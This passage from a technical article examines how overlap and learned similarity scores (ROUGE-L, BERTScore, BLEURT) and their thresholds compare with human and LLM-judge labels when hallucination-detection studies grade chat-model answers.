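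This selection makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The judge accepted about 55% of the sample, but only 36% to 39% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers, so the sample contains unusually many answers that the judge accepts and ROUGE rejects. With the judge's labels in place of human ones on the full datasets, ROUGE's precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, averaged over three datasets with no examples in the prompt. These figures are approximate because the judge also makes mistakes, but they are a better guide to ordinary performance than 0.40.

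### Equivalence to the reference

Santilli and colleagues randomly sampled 150 questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each in one sentence. They collected four annotations per answer from paid, fluent English speakers, who judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference and set aside their own knowledge.

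That instruction should favour overlap scores, because the annotators had no reason to penalise false details that the reference doesn't cover. Even so, most of the lexical and embedding-based rules used in earlier papers agreed poorly with the annotators. Some showed no agreement because their thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label. Two methods that rely on language models agreed best: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct prompted as a judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to assess whether one text is consistent with another.

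ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next, ahead of the F1 version. This makes sense because the replies were one sentence long, which leaves little room for a list of guesses, the main weakness of recall. BERTScore ranked lower, even though Santilli and colleagues had chosen its threshold of 0.8 to maximize agreement with these same annotators.

The main limitation is that all 450 answers come from one modest-sized model and share a single format. The result is most relevant to benchmarks that ask chat models for one complete sentence.

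### Factual correctness

Valjakka and colleagues tested overlap labels against the stricter criterion, under which any false detail makes an answer a hallucination. They sampled 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

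One annotator labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.69. Every comparison used the first annotator's labels as the truth, with the 29 disagreements left uncorrected.

For the similarity scores, the researchers tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, separately for each answering model. The "tuned" columns below use the threshold that gave the highest kappa on the same answers being scored, so they show the best case. The "held-out" columns use a threshold chosen on two-thirds of the answers and applied to the rest. All figures are kappas with the human labels.

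| Answering model | ROUGE-L, tuned | ROUGE-L, held-out | BERTScore, tuned | BERTScore, held-out | Strict entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

At best, ROUGE-L and BERTScore reach only about half to three-fifths of the agreement between two people. In raw terms, tuned ROUGE-L matched the human label on 70% to 76% of answers, while the second annotator matched it on 90%. METEOR did no better even though it also counts synonyms as matches, with tuned kappas of 0.38 to 0.42.

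The strict entailment rule uses a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It accepts an answer only if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the answer follows from the reference. People accepted 499 of the 900 answers, but the rule rejected 468 of those because a reference of a few words does not support most of what a chat model writes in a full answer. The rule tests whether an answer is faithful to the reference, while the annotators judged whether it was factually correct, so kappas near zero do not show that the model is bad at recognising entailment. Lowering the required probability to 1%, the best value for all three answering models, raised the kappas to between 0.22 and 0.40.

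The researchers capped the length of answers, and 258 of the 900 stop in mid-text, most of them on TruthfulQA. Held-out ROUGE-L reached a kappa of 0.45 on the complete answers and 0.25 on the truncated ones. BERTScore's kappa fell similarly, from 0.45 to 0.24, while the second annotator's agreement with the first fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The truncated answers lower the overall figures, but even on complete answers, ROUGE-L's agreement is far below the human level.

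### Why the early check looked so much better

Kuhn and colleagues reported raw agreement, while most later researchers reported kappa, so their results look further apart than they are. The next table shows results from three of the studies on both scales. The kappas for Wang and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages. Those for Kuhn and colleagues depend on the assumption that people accepted about as many answers as the rule did.

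| Answers | Label rule | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT on TriviaQA (Kuhn and colleagues) | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 96% | about 0.9 |
| OPT on CoQA (Kuhn and colleagues) | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 89% | about 0.6 |
| DPR + FiD on Natural Questions (Wang and colleagues) | Exact match | 90% | 0.78 |
| Four language models on Natural Questions (Wang and colleagues) | Answer contains a reference | 80–85% | 0.57–0.69 |
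| Three chat models on three datasets (Valjakka and colleagues) | ROUGE-L, tuned | 70–76% | 0.40–0.48 |

Measured by kappa, the CoQA result is not much higher than the later ones, but the difference is real. The form of the answers is the most likely explanation for most of it.

OPT is a base model, so it continues a text in the style of what came before and isn't trained as a chat assistant. For TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues put ten example questions in the prompt with answers such as "The Full Monty" and "James Stewart", and OPT copied that style. For CoQA, the prompt contained the earlier questions in the conversation with their reference answers. The researchers also cut off anything OPT wrote after it began inventing a new question. The resulting answers were very short, and many were identical to the reference, so a label rule was very unlikely to mislabel them. On TriviaQA, 39.4% of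 all answers matched a reference exactly and 50.6% passed the ROUGE-L rule, so almost four in five of the passing answers were exact matches. The proportion on CoQA was about the same.

The table's rows differ in dataset, model, rule and criterion as well as answer length. Studies that gave the same model the same questions with and without examples in the prompt provide better evidence. When Kamalloo and colleagues added 64 examples to InstructGPT's prompt, its exact-match accuracy rose by 21 points and its human-judged accuracy rose by 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from a change in answer format.

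Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ROUGE-L and five examples, using the LLM judge where Kamalloo and colleagues used people. These are the shares of TriviaQA answers that each label source marked correct:

| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | LLM judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 29.0% | 64.8% | 35.8 points |
| Mistral, five examples | 53.8% | 69.7% | 15.9 points |
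| Llama, no examples | 58.8% | 71.1% | 12.3 points |
| Llama, five examples | 63.7% | 69.4% | 5.7 points |

Examples in the prompt more than halved the gap for both models but didn't remove it, and Mistral's remaining gap of almost 16 points still means many disputed labels. A small gap can also overstate agreement, because wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers cancel out in the total. The precision of ROUGE's "incorrect" labels, measured against the judge, avoids this problem. Averaged across the three datasets, it rose from 0.63 to 0.74 for Mistral and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama.

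The judges' different criteria probably explain part of the remaining difference. Kuhn and colleagues judged short answers with the reference in view, while Valjakka and colleagues' annotator looked for false details anywhere in a much longer text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Santilli and colleagues also found poor agreement when they asked only for equivalence. The early check remains good evidence for base models that imitate short example answers, but it provides little evidence about a chat model that replies in sentences, even with the same datasets and threshold.

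### Why ROUGE-L fails correct answers in one study and passes wrong ones in another

ROUGE-L's most common type of error differed between the two studies, mainly because their thresholds differed. Janiak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, and 100 of the 103 errors in their sample were correct answers marked wrong. Valjakka and colleagues used tuned thresholds of 0.06 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, and 197 of the 245 errors in their data were wrong answers marked correct.

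At a threshold of 0.3, an answer that contains a one-word reference passes only if it has 5 words or fewer. The limit is 32 words at 0.06 and 65 at 0.03. Chat models often write dozens of words, so only a very low threshold lets most of their correct answers through. Of the three models, Mistral wrote the longest answers and had the lowest best threshold.

Such a low threshold requires almost no overlap. If a reference has 8 words and an answer has 50, a single shared word gives a score of 2/58, or about 0.034, which is enough to pass at Mistral's threshold even if that word is "the". Wrong answers often share at least that much with the reference, especially on TruthfulQA, where most references are full sentences.

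The correct 19-word answer about the River Yarra from the previous section scores 0.10 against "Melbourne", while the invented wrong answer "Frankenstein was written by Percy Shelley" scores 0.25 against "Mary Shelley". A threshold of 0.3 rejects both, so it fails the correct answer. A threshold of 0.06 accepts both, so it passes the wrong one. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.25 gets both wrong. Tuning the threshold changes which errors occur, but no threshold grades both answers correctly, because the wrong one scores higher.

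After tuning, BERTScore wrongly failed about as many answers as it wrongly passed (128 and 127 across the three models), although the balance differed between models.

Overlap labels can make a model look more or less reliable than human judges find it, depending on whether they mark too few or too many answers wrong. In Janiak and colleagues' sample, people judged 35% of the answers incorrect, while ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 marked about 84% incorrect. For Mistral in Valjakka and colleagues' data, people found hallucinations in 51% of the answers, while ROUGE-L at its tuned threshold labeled only about 25% as hallucinated.

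## Are BLEURT and other learned similarity scores more reliable?

Researchers developed learned similarity scores partly to credit rewordings that word counting misses, such as "elevation" for "relief". The same flexibility leads these scores to credit wrong answers that resemble the right one. In the comparisons below, learned scores do slightly better than ROUGE at best and often worse.

### How BLEURT works

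Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to predict how a person would rate a sentence when comparing it with a reference sentence. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. BERT reads the two sentences together and turns the pair into a vector v. A final layer converts the vector into a single number:

score = W · v + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT itself to make the squared difference between the score and the human rating as small as possible.

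Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues trained the model in two stages:

1. **Altered sentences.** They took 1.8 million Wikipedia sentences and made about 6.5 million altered versions. They masked words and let BERT fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, and deleted words at random. The model then learned to predict nine properties of each pair, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other.
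2. **Human ratings.** They then trained the model on ratings of machine translations from WMT, an annual translation competition. The training sets ranged from about 5,000 to 148,000 rated sentences, depending on the year.

BLEURT works well on translations. On the 2017 competition data, its average correlation with human ratings across seven languages was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU.

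Judging answers is a different task from judging translations. A translation should say the same thing as its reference at about the same length, so one with ten extra words is usually bad. A chat model's answer can be that much longer than its reference and still be correct. BLEURT also doesn't take the question as input, so it cannot detect when the extra words only repeat the question.

### What a BLEURT score means

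Google Research, which publishes BLEURT, says the score shows how fluent a sentence is and how well it conveys the reference's meaning. The competition's organisers asked raters only about meaning, but the raters' answers correlated strongly with fluency. This is a problem for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent by definition.

A BLEURT score is therefore a predicted rating, not a probability of being correct. If it were a well-calibrated probability, half of the answers that score 0.5 would be correct. BLEURT's training doesn't ensure this, because it didn't use answers that people had marked right or wrong. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. A researcher could estimate the share of correct answers at each score from a hand-labelled sample, but those estimates might not hold for another dataset or answering model.

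The scale also depends on the checkpoint, which is one saved version of the trained model. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the documentation for these versions, warns that their scores are not directly comparable. A score of 0.5 illustrates the problem:

- The older checkpoints imitate ratings that the organisers had standardised for each rater. On that scale, 0 is a rater's average and 0.5 is half a standard deviation above it.
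- BLEURT-20, which Google Research has recommended since October 2021, gives scores roughly between 0 and 1. Here 0 indicates random output and 1 a perfect match, so 0.5 is halfway between them.

BLEURT-20's training data included about 430,000 rated translations and 160,000 artificial pairs. Some of the artificial pairs matched a reference with an exact copy of itself, as an example of perfect output, and others matched it with random tokens, as an example of catastrophic output. A fluent wrong answer, such as "Percy Shelley" when the reference is "Mary Shelley", resembles neither kind of example.

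Checkpoints also differ in how much text they can process. The previously recommended one accepts 128 tokens for the reference and the answer together, while BLEURT-20 accepts 512. The software cuts off anything beyond the limit, so an older checkpoint may score a long chat answer based on only part of it.

Google Research also warns that individual scores are noisy and recommends averaging them over many sentences to evaluate a system. On translations into English from 2020, BLEURT-20's scores for individual segments had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with human ratings, although some of the disagreement may come from noise in the ratings. As with ROUGE, averaging doesn't help a rule that labels each answer by its own score.

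### BERTScore and sentence embeddings

BERTScore doesn't learn from human ratings. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector that depends on the token and the words around it. BERTScore matches each token in the answer to the most similar token in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. Matching in the other direction gives recall, and the two combine into F1 as in ROUGE. The main difference from word counting is that two different words can match partially.

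A simpler method gives each whole text one embedding and measures the angle between the two vectors. This is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the formula is the same. A label rule then accepts every answer that scores above some threshold.

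In Valjakka and colleagues' data, BERTScore agreed with human labels only about as well as ROUGE-L did.

### Why "1813" can score close to "1831"

Language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. BERT's training consists largely of filling gaps, and both "1813" and "1831" fit well in "The novel was published in ___", so training tends to give them similar vectors. This is useful for many purposes, since both are years in the early nineteenth century, but only "1813" is correct when the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was published. Two cities or two novelists can cause the same problem. How close the vectors are depends on the model and the surrounding text.

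ROUGE handles this case better. "1813" and "1831" are different words, so the score is 0.

BLEURT's first training stage can include this kind of error. For example, BERT might fill a gap at the end of "Pride and Prejudice was published in 1813" with "1831". The two versions share six of seven words, so the model learns to predict a ROUGE score of 0.86. It should also learn to predict a contradiction, which counts against similarity. The translation ratings then determine how much a wrong year lowers the final score. A rater judging the whole sentence may take off only part of the mark for one wrong date, whereas a person grading it as an answer to when the novel was published would fail it.

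### Two ways to label TruthfulQA answers

TruthfulQA is unusual because it stores false reference answers as well as true ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, used both in their similarity-based labels. (This is Stephanie Lin, not the developer of ROUGE.) For an answer a, they found the most similar true reference and the most similar false reference, then subtracted one score from the other:

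d(a) = (highest similarity to a true reference) − (highest similarity to a false reference)

A positive difference means that the answer is closer to something true than to anything listed as false.

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) presents a detector that looks for patterns in a model's hidden states, using unlabelled answers. To test it, Du and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if its BLEURT score against the ground truth was above 0.5. They cite Lin and colleagues for the choice of BLEURT, but their rule doesn't use the false references, perhaps partly because they also tested on TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDi QA, which don't supply lists of false answers.

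One TruthfulQA question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" A true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot". Suppose the closest false reference is "You may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot". The table uses ROUGE-1 F1 because it is easy to check by hand, but the two rules work the same way with BLEURT. The first answer is from GPT-3, and the others are invented.

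| Answer | Similarity to true reference | Similarity to false reference | Difference rule | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" (false) | 0.64 | 1.00 | False | True |
| "Nothing harmful, although the popping sound can annoy people sitting near you" (true) | 0.17 | 0.09 | True | False |
| "Nothing, but you will lose a lot of your hearing" (false) | 0.48 | 0.38 | True | False |

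The fixed threshold gets the first two answers wrong. GPT-3's answer and the true reference both repeat most of the question, so they look alike despite disagreeing. The false reference repeats the question too, so subtracting its score removes much of this shared similarity. The second answer is far from both references because of its wording, but it is slightly closer to the true one.

The third answer shows a weakness of the difference rule. The rule labels every answer true or false, so it can label a false answer true if that answer is not on the list of false answers.

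The difference rule also depends less on the checkpoint's scale. If one checkpoint scored every pair 0.2 higher than another did, the difference would stay the same, but many answers would cross a threshold of 0.5. More generally, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the sign of the difference unchanged. Real checkpoints sometimes order answers differently, so the sign can still change from one checkpoint to another. The HaloScope paper gives the 0.5 threshold without specifying the checkpoint, and the number has little meaning without it.

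Labels can affect how a detector is built as well as its test score. Du and colleagues used 100 validation questions to choose HaloScope's settings, such as which layer of the model to read. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) start training a related detector from as few as 32 labelled answers, so one wrong label makes up about 3% of that initial set.

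Du and colleagues repeated part of their test with ROUGE-L labels, also at a threshold of 0.5. HaloScope still came first, but the order of the competing detectors on TruthfulQA changed. This check is useful but rather limited, because ROUGE and BLEURT can make the same mistakes. Training for the older BLEURT checkpoints included predicting ROUGE scores.

HaloScope's first author has since switched to an LLM judge for the main labels, as a co-author of the paper by Fang and colleagues.

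### BLEURT and human truth labels in 2021

Lin and colleagues labelled model answers as true or false by hand, then measured how often each automatic method gave the same label. They tested 19 combinations of model and prompt, mostly using versions of GPT-3 and similar models. They applied the difference rule to both ROUGE-1 and BLEURT scores. The comparison also included GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 they trained to label answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false.

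The first column of percentages shows how often a rule that calls every answer false would be right:

| Answers | Always "false" | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 64.3% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging falsehoods | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 46.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
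| Average of all 19 combinations | 61.7% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 89.9% |
| Human participant | 6% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

BLEURT beat ROUGE-1 on 15 of the 19 combinations, but its average advantage was less than two percentage points. It was 90.8% accurate on GPT-3's default answers, but labeling every answer false would have been almost 80% accurate. On the long-form answers, which are probably closest in length to a chat model's, BLEURT was only about three points more accurate than labeling every answer false.

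About 94% of the human participant's answers were true, but BLEURT's labels matched the human labels on only 72%. At least 22% of all the answers must therefore have been true answers that BLEURT marked false. This result may be a better guide to recent models than the GPT-3 results, since recent models are more truthful, but it covers only one person's answers to 250 questions.

GPT-judge did much better, partly because it had an easier task. Its training data included the benchmark's reference answers and other models' labelled answers to the same 817 questions. Lin and colleagues left out answers from the family of models they were testing, so the results show that GPT-judge could judge a new model's answers, but only to questions it had trained on. It also struggled with long answers, particularly those that mixed true and false statements or added a lot of detail.

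These figures are mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues first released the paper in September 2021, a month before Google Research recommended BLEURT-20, so the BLEURT results probably come from an older checkpoint. More importantly, the figures come from tests of the difference rule and are little evidence of how well a fixed threshold of 0.5 would work. Du and colleagues do not report comparing their BLEURT labels with human judgments. A researcher who wants to use their rule on chat-model answers should therefore check a sample by hand, using the same checkpoint and prompt as in the main experiment.

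### Learned scores compared with ROUGE on chat-model answers

In a more recent paper, *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues compared several similarity scores, though not BLEURT, with GPT-4o-mini's labels for answers from Llama and Mistral. Besides ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, they tested SummaC, which uses entailment models to check whether a summary is consistent with its source, and UniEval, a model trained to evaluate generated text.

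AUROC here is the probability that an answer the judge accepted has a higher similarity score than one the judge rejected, so it evaluates the similarity scores rather than a detector. Precision again refers to the "incorrect" labels. The figures are averages over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with no examples in the prompt.

| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Precision, Llama | Precision, Mistral |
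|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| SummaC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The learned scores ranked the answers better than BLEU did but worse than ROUGE, which did best for both models. The judge's labels also contain errors, so small differences mean little, but ROUGE leads BERTScore by about 0.1 for both models.

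Short reference answers probably explain part of this result. A wrong answer often shares no words with a one-word reference, so its ROUGE score is 0. A long correct answer that contains the reference scores low, but above 0. BERTScore separates the two less clearly because it gives partial credit for related words, including wrong years and names.

ROUGE ranks answers well but labels many of them wrongly, which is possible because only the labels depend on the threshold. For Mistral, more than a third of the answers that ROUGE marked incorrect were correct according to the judge. Suppose three correct answers score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and two incorrect ones score 0.05 and 0. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.1 labels every answer correctly, but a threshold of 0.3 marks all five incorrect, so the precision of the "incorrect" label is only 0.4.

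## How much do the labels depend on the threshold?

Turning an overlap score into a truth label requires a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. For ROUGE-L alone, they have tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and their main results use values such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The same answer can therefore be labeled correct in one paper and a hallucination in another.

### Label rules in use

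The most lenient common rule comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who counted any answer with a ROUGE-L score above 0.3 as correct. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) uses the same rule to test a detector that gives an answer a higher confidence score when the model's other likely answers are close to it in meaning.

Many other papers use a threshold of 0.5. According to Valjakka and colleagues, these include the EigenScore paper, the paper by Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, and the paper that introduced SAR, a detector that gives more weight to the tokens and sentences that matter most to the meaning. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapted SAR's approach to medical questions and also used 0.5.

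Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used a stricter threshold of 0.7 in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, and repeated their tests at 0.8 and 0.9. Their method, ASPIRE, trains a language model to evaluate its own answers so that it can withhold the doubtful ones.

Other scores also have thresholds. Santilli and colleagues report that a 2024 paper on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues used token F1 with a threshold of 0.3. HaloScope used BLEURT with a threshold of 0.5.

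| Paper or method | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.3 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L | 0.3 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Token F1 | 0.3 |
| SAR | ROUGE-L or sentence-embedding similarity | 0.5 for either |
| EigenScore | ROUGE-L; cosine similarity | 0.5; 0.9 |
| Yin, Srinivasa and Chang | ROUGE-L | 0.5 |
| Wang, Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L; sentence similarity | 0.5 for each |
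| HaloScope | BLEURT | 0.5 |
| ASPIRE | ROUGE-L | 0.7, also 0.8 and 0.9 |

Second-hand lists of thresholds can be wrong. The table in Santilli and colleagues' paper lists 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues, who used 0.3 for their main results and 0.5 only in a robustness test.

Few of these authors gave evidence for their choice of threshold. Kuhn and colleagues compared their labels with human ones, but only at 0.3, so they showed that 0.3 worked well on their answers but not that it worked best. Qiu and Miikkulainen cite Kuhn and colleagues for the rule, and Wang, Duan and colleagues simply call 0.5 predefined. Only Chen and colleagues compared several thresholds, checking nine against human labels before choosing one.

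### Five answers to one question

An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. The question is who discovered penicillin, and the reference answer is "Alexander Fleming". The first four answers are correct and the last is wrong.

| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L F1 | Above 0.1? | Above 0.3? | Above 0.5? | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexander Fleming" | 2 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
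| "It was Alexander Fleming" | 4 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Penicillin was discovered by Alexander Fleming in 1928" | 8 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Penicillin was discovered by the Scottish bacteriologist Alexander Fleming, who noticed in 1928 that mould had killed bacteria in a dish" | 21 | 0.17 | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Alexander Graham Bell" | 3 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Accuracy according to the rule** | | | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
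| **Labels that are right** | | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The true accuracy is 80%. At a threshold of 0.3, the rule also gives 80%, but only because its two errors cancel out. It marks the correct 21-word answer as wrong and the incorrect answer "Alexander Graham Bell" as right. No threshold labels all five answers correctly, because "Alexander Graham Bell" scores the same as the correct eight-word answer.

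Measured accuracy depends less on the threshold when many answers match the reference exactly. For Kuhn and colleagues' model, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 45.6% on TriviaQA and from 82.4% to 76.6% on CoQA.

### How Chen and colleagues chose 0.7

Chen and colleagues reasoned that an answer that scores 0 is almost certainly wrong and one that scores 1 is almost certainly right, so they focused their labelling on the answers in between. For each of CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, they judged 200 of these answers from the model OPT-2.7B by hand and measured how well each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

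The published precision and recall imply that the CoQA and TriviaQA samples each contained 160 answers hand-labeled as wrong, and the SQuAD sample contained 139.

| Threshold | CoQA: wrongly passed / wrongly failed | TriviaQA: wrongly passed / wrongly failed | SQuAD: wrongly passed / wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 124 / 0 | 141 / 0 | 71 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 87 / 0 | 95 / 2 | 37 / 7 |
| 0.5 | 63 / 2 | 60 / 3 | 29 / 18 |
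| 0.7 | 16 / 10 | 2 / 24 | 8 / 41 |
| 0.9 | 1 / 38 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 60 |

Chen and colleagues had safety-critical uses in mind, where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. They therefore wanted a rule that rejects at least 90% of the wrong answers, and 0.7 is the lowest threshold they tested that does so on all three datasets.

However, at a threshold of 0.7, the rule fails 41 of the 61 correct SQuAD answers in the sample. The paper presents one such case as an example of a wrong prediction. When asked who directed the CIA from 1976, the model answered "George H W Bush", and the reference was "George Bush". Both names refer to the same man, but they score 0.67.

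Scores of about 0.67 are very common with short texts. A two-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.67, as does a one-word answer that matches half of a two-word reference. In the TriviaQA sample, 77 of the 200 answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the share of wrong answers caught from 63% to 99%, but it also marks 20 more correct answers as wrong.

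By contrast, moving the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 hardly changes the labels on TriviaQA. An answer scored against a one-word reference can get 1 or 0.67 but nothing in between, so all three of Chen and colleagues' thresholds give it the same label. The most accurate model they trained had a TriviaQA accuracy of 29.2% at 0.7 and 28.3% at 0.9. Repeating a test at 0.8 and 0.9 is therefore a weak robustness check on this dataset.

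The counts at 0.3 seem to conflict with the 96% agreement that Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA. Much of the difference comes from the sampling, because Kuhn and colleagues drew from all answers, and only about 11% of theirs passed the rule without matching a reference exactly. If 78% of those were wrong, as in the later sample, the rule would have mislabelled about 9% of all answers, still about twice the 4% disagreement they found. The larger model in the earlier study may explain the rest, or the later labellers may have been stricter.

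ASPIRE also needs labels for training, and for these Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. They had judged ten generated answers to each of 50 training questions per dataset and found that no wrong answer passed at that threshold. So the model learns from clean examples of correct answers, but its examples of wrong answers can include correct ones with an extra word or two.

### The best threshold varies with the answers

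In Chen and colleagues' samples, a threshold of 0.7 gives the fewest errors for CoQA and TriviaQA, but 0.4 gives the fewest for SQuAD. Leaving out answers that score 0 or 1 doesn't affect this comparison, because those answers keep the same labels at every threshold in between.

Chat models need far lower values, as the tuned thresholds of Valjakka and colleagues show.

| Answers | Best ROUGE-L threshold |
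|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B on CoQA | 0.7 |
| OPT-2.7B on TriviaQA | 0.7 |
| OPT-2.7B on SQuAD | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B on three datasets | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B on three datasets | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B on three datasets | 0.03 |

For the chat models, the customary threshold of 0.3 is four to ten times the best value, and 0.5 is even further from it. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Valjakka and colleagues repeatedly chose the threshold using two-thirds of the answers, and it stayed within 0.06–0.10 for Llama, 0.06–0.07 for Gemma, and 0.03–0.04 for Mistral.

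The two groups judged answers by different criteria, which may explain some of the gap between 0.7 and 0.03, but most of it probably comes from answer length, since every extra word lowers the score. The five example answers in Chen and colleagues' TriviaQA prompt were all single words, such as "Chicago" and "Golding", while the chat models wrote full sentences or paragraphs.

Santilli and colleagues plotted agreement with human annotators against the threshold for several scores. For ROUGE-L F1, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, agreement depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold for these scores differed between TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and it also depended strongly on how wordy the answers were.

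A badly chosen threshold can give nearly every answer the same label, which is why some of the rules Santilli and colleagues tested showed no agreement with people. With one-word references, for example, a threshold of 0.5 marks nearly every full-sentence answer wrong.

ROUGE-L recall and AlignScore were much less sensitive to the threshold. Against a one-word reference, recall is either 0 or 1, so any threshold between them gives the same labels. AlignScore gives most correct answers a high score and most incorrect ones a low score, whatever their length, so a wide range of thresholds gives similar labels. An LLM judge that replies only "correct" or "incorrect" needs no threshold, although its prompt still has to specify how strict it should be.

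### AUROC and the hidden threshold

AUROC needs no threshold for the detector's score, but somebody still has to choose the one behind the labels.

Suppose a detector gives the five penicillin answers, in the order of the table, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, where a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. With true labels, Bell is the only incorrect answer, and it outscores three of the four correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.75. The label rule gives other results:

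- At 0.1, every answer counts as correct, so AUROC is undefined.
- At 0.3, only the 21-word answer counts as incorrect. It outscores two of the other four, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.
- At 0.5, the last three answers count as incorrect, and all of them outscore the first two, so the AUROC is 1.
- At 0.7, only the first answer counts as correct. It has the lowest score, so the AUROC is again 1.

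The detector's scores stay the same when the threshold changes. Santilli and colleagues note that some measures of detector performance avoid the arbitrary threshold by using the similarity score itself as a graded measure of correctness. However, a long correct answer still gets a low grade.

### Detector results at different thresholds

Three groups repeated their experiments with other thresholds. Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy, a baseline that divides each sampled answer's log-probability by its length and does not account for meaning.

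| Label rule | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: normalised entropy | CoQA: semantic entropy | CoQA: normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| Exact match | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.675 | 0.673 |

The rule for marking an answer correct barely affects the AUROC on TriviaQA. On CoQA, semantic entropy loses more than nine points between the most lenient rule and the strictest, and its lead over the baseline shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.2. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that their results were relatively insensitive to the rule, which fits TriviaQA better than CoQA. They attribute the low exact-match figures on CoQA to its wide variety of acceptable answers, which makes an exact match too demanding.

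Qiu and Miikkulainen tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 with seven language models on four datasets. Semantic density did best overall at every threshold. As the threshold rose, its AUROC generally increased while that of most of the six competing methods fell, so the size of its advantage depended on the threshold.

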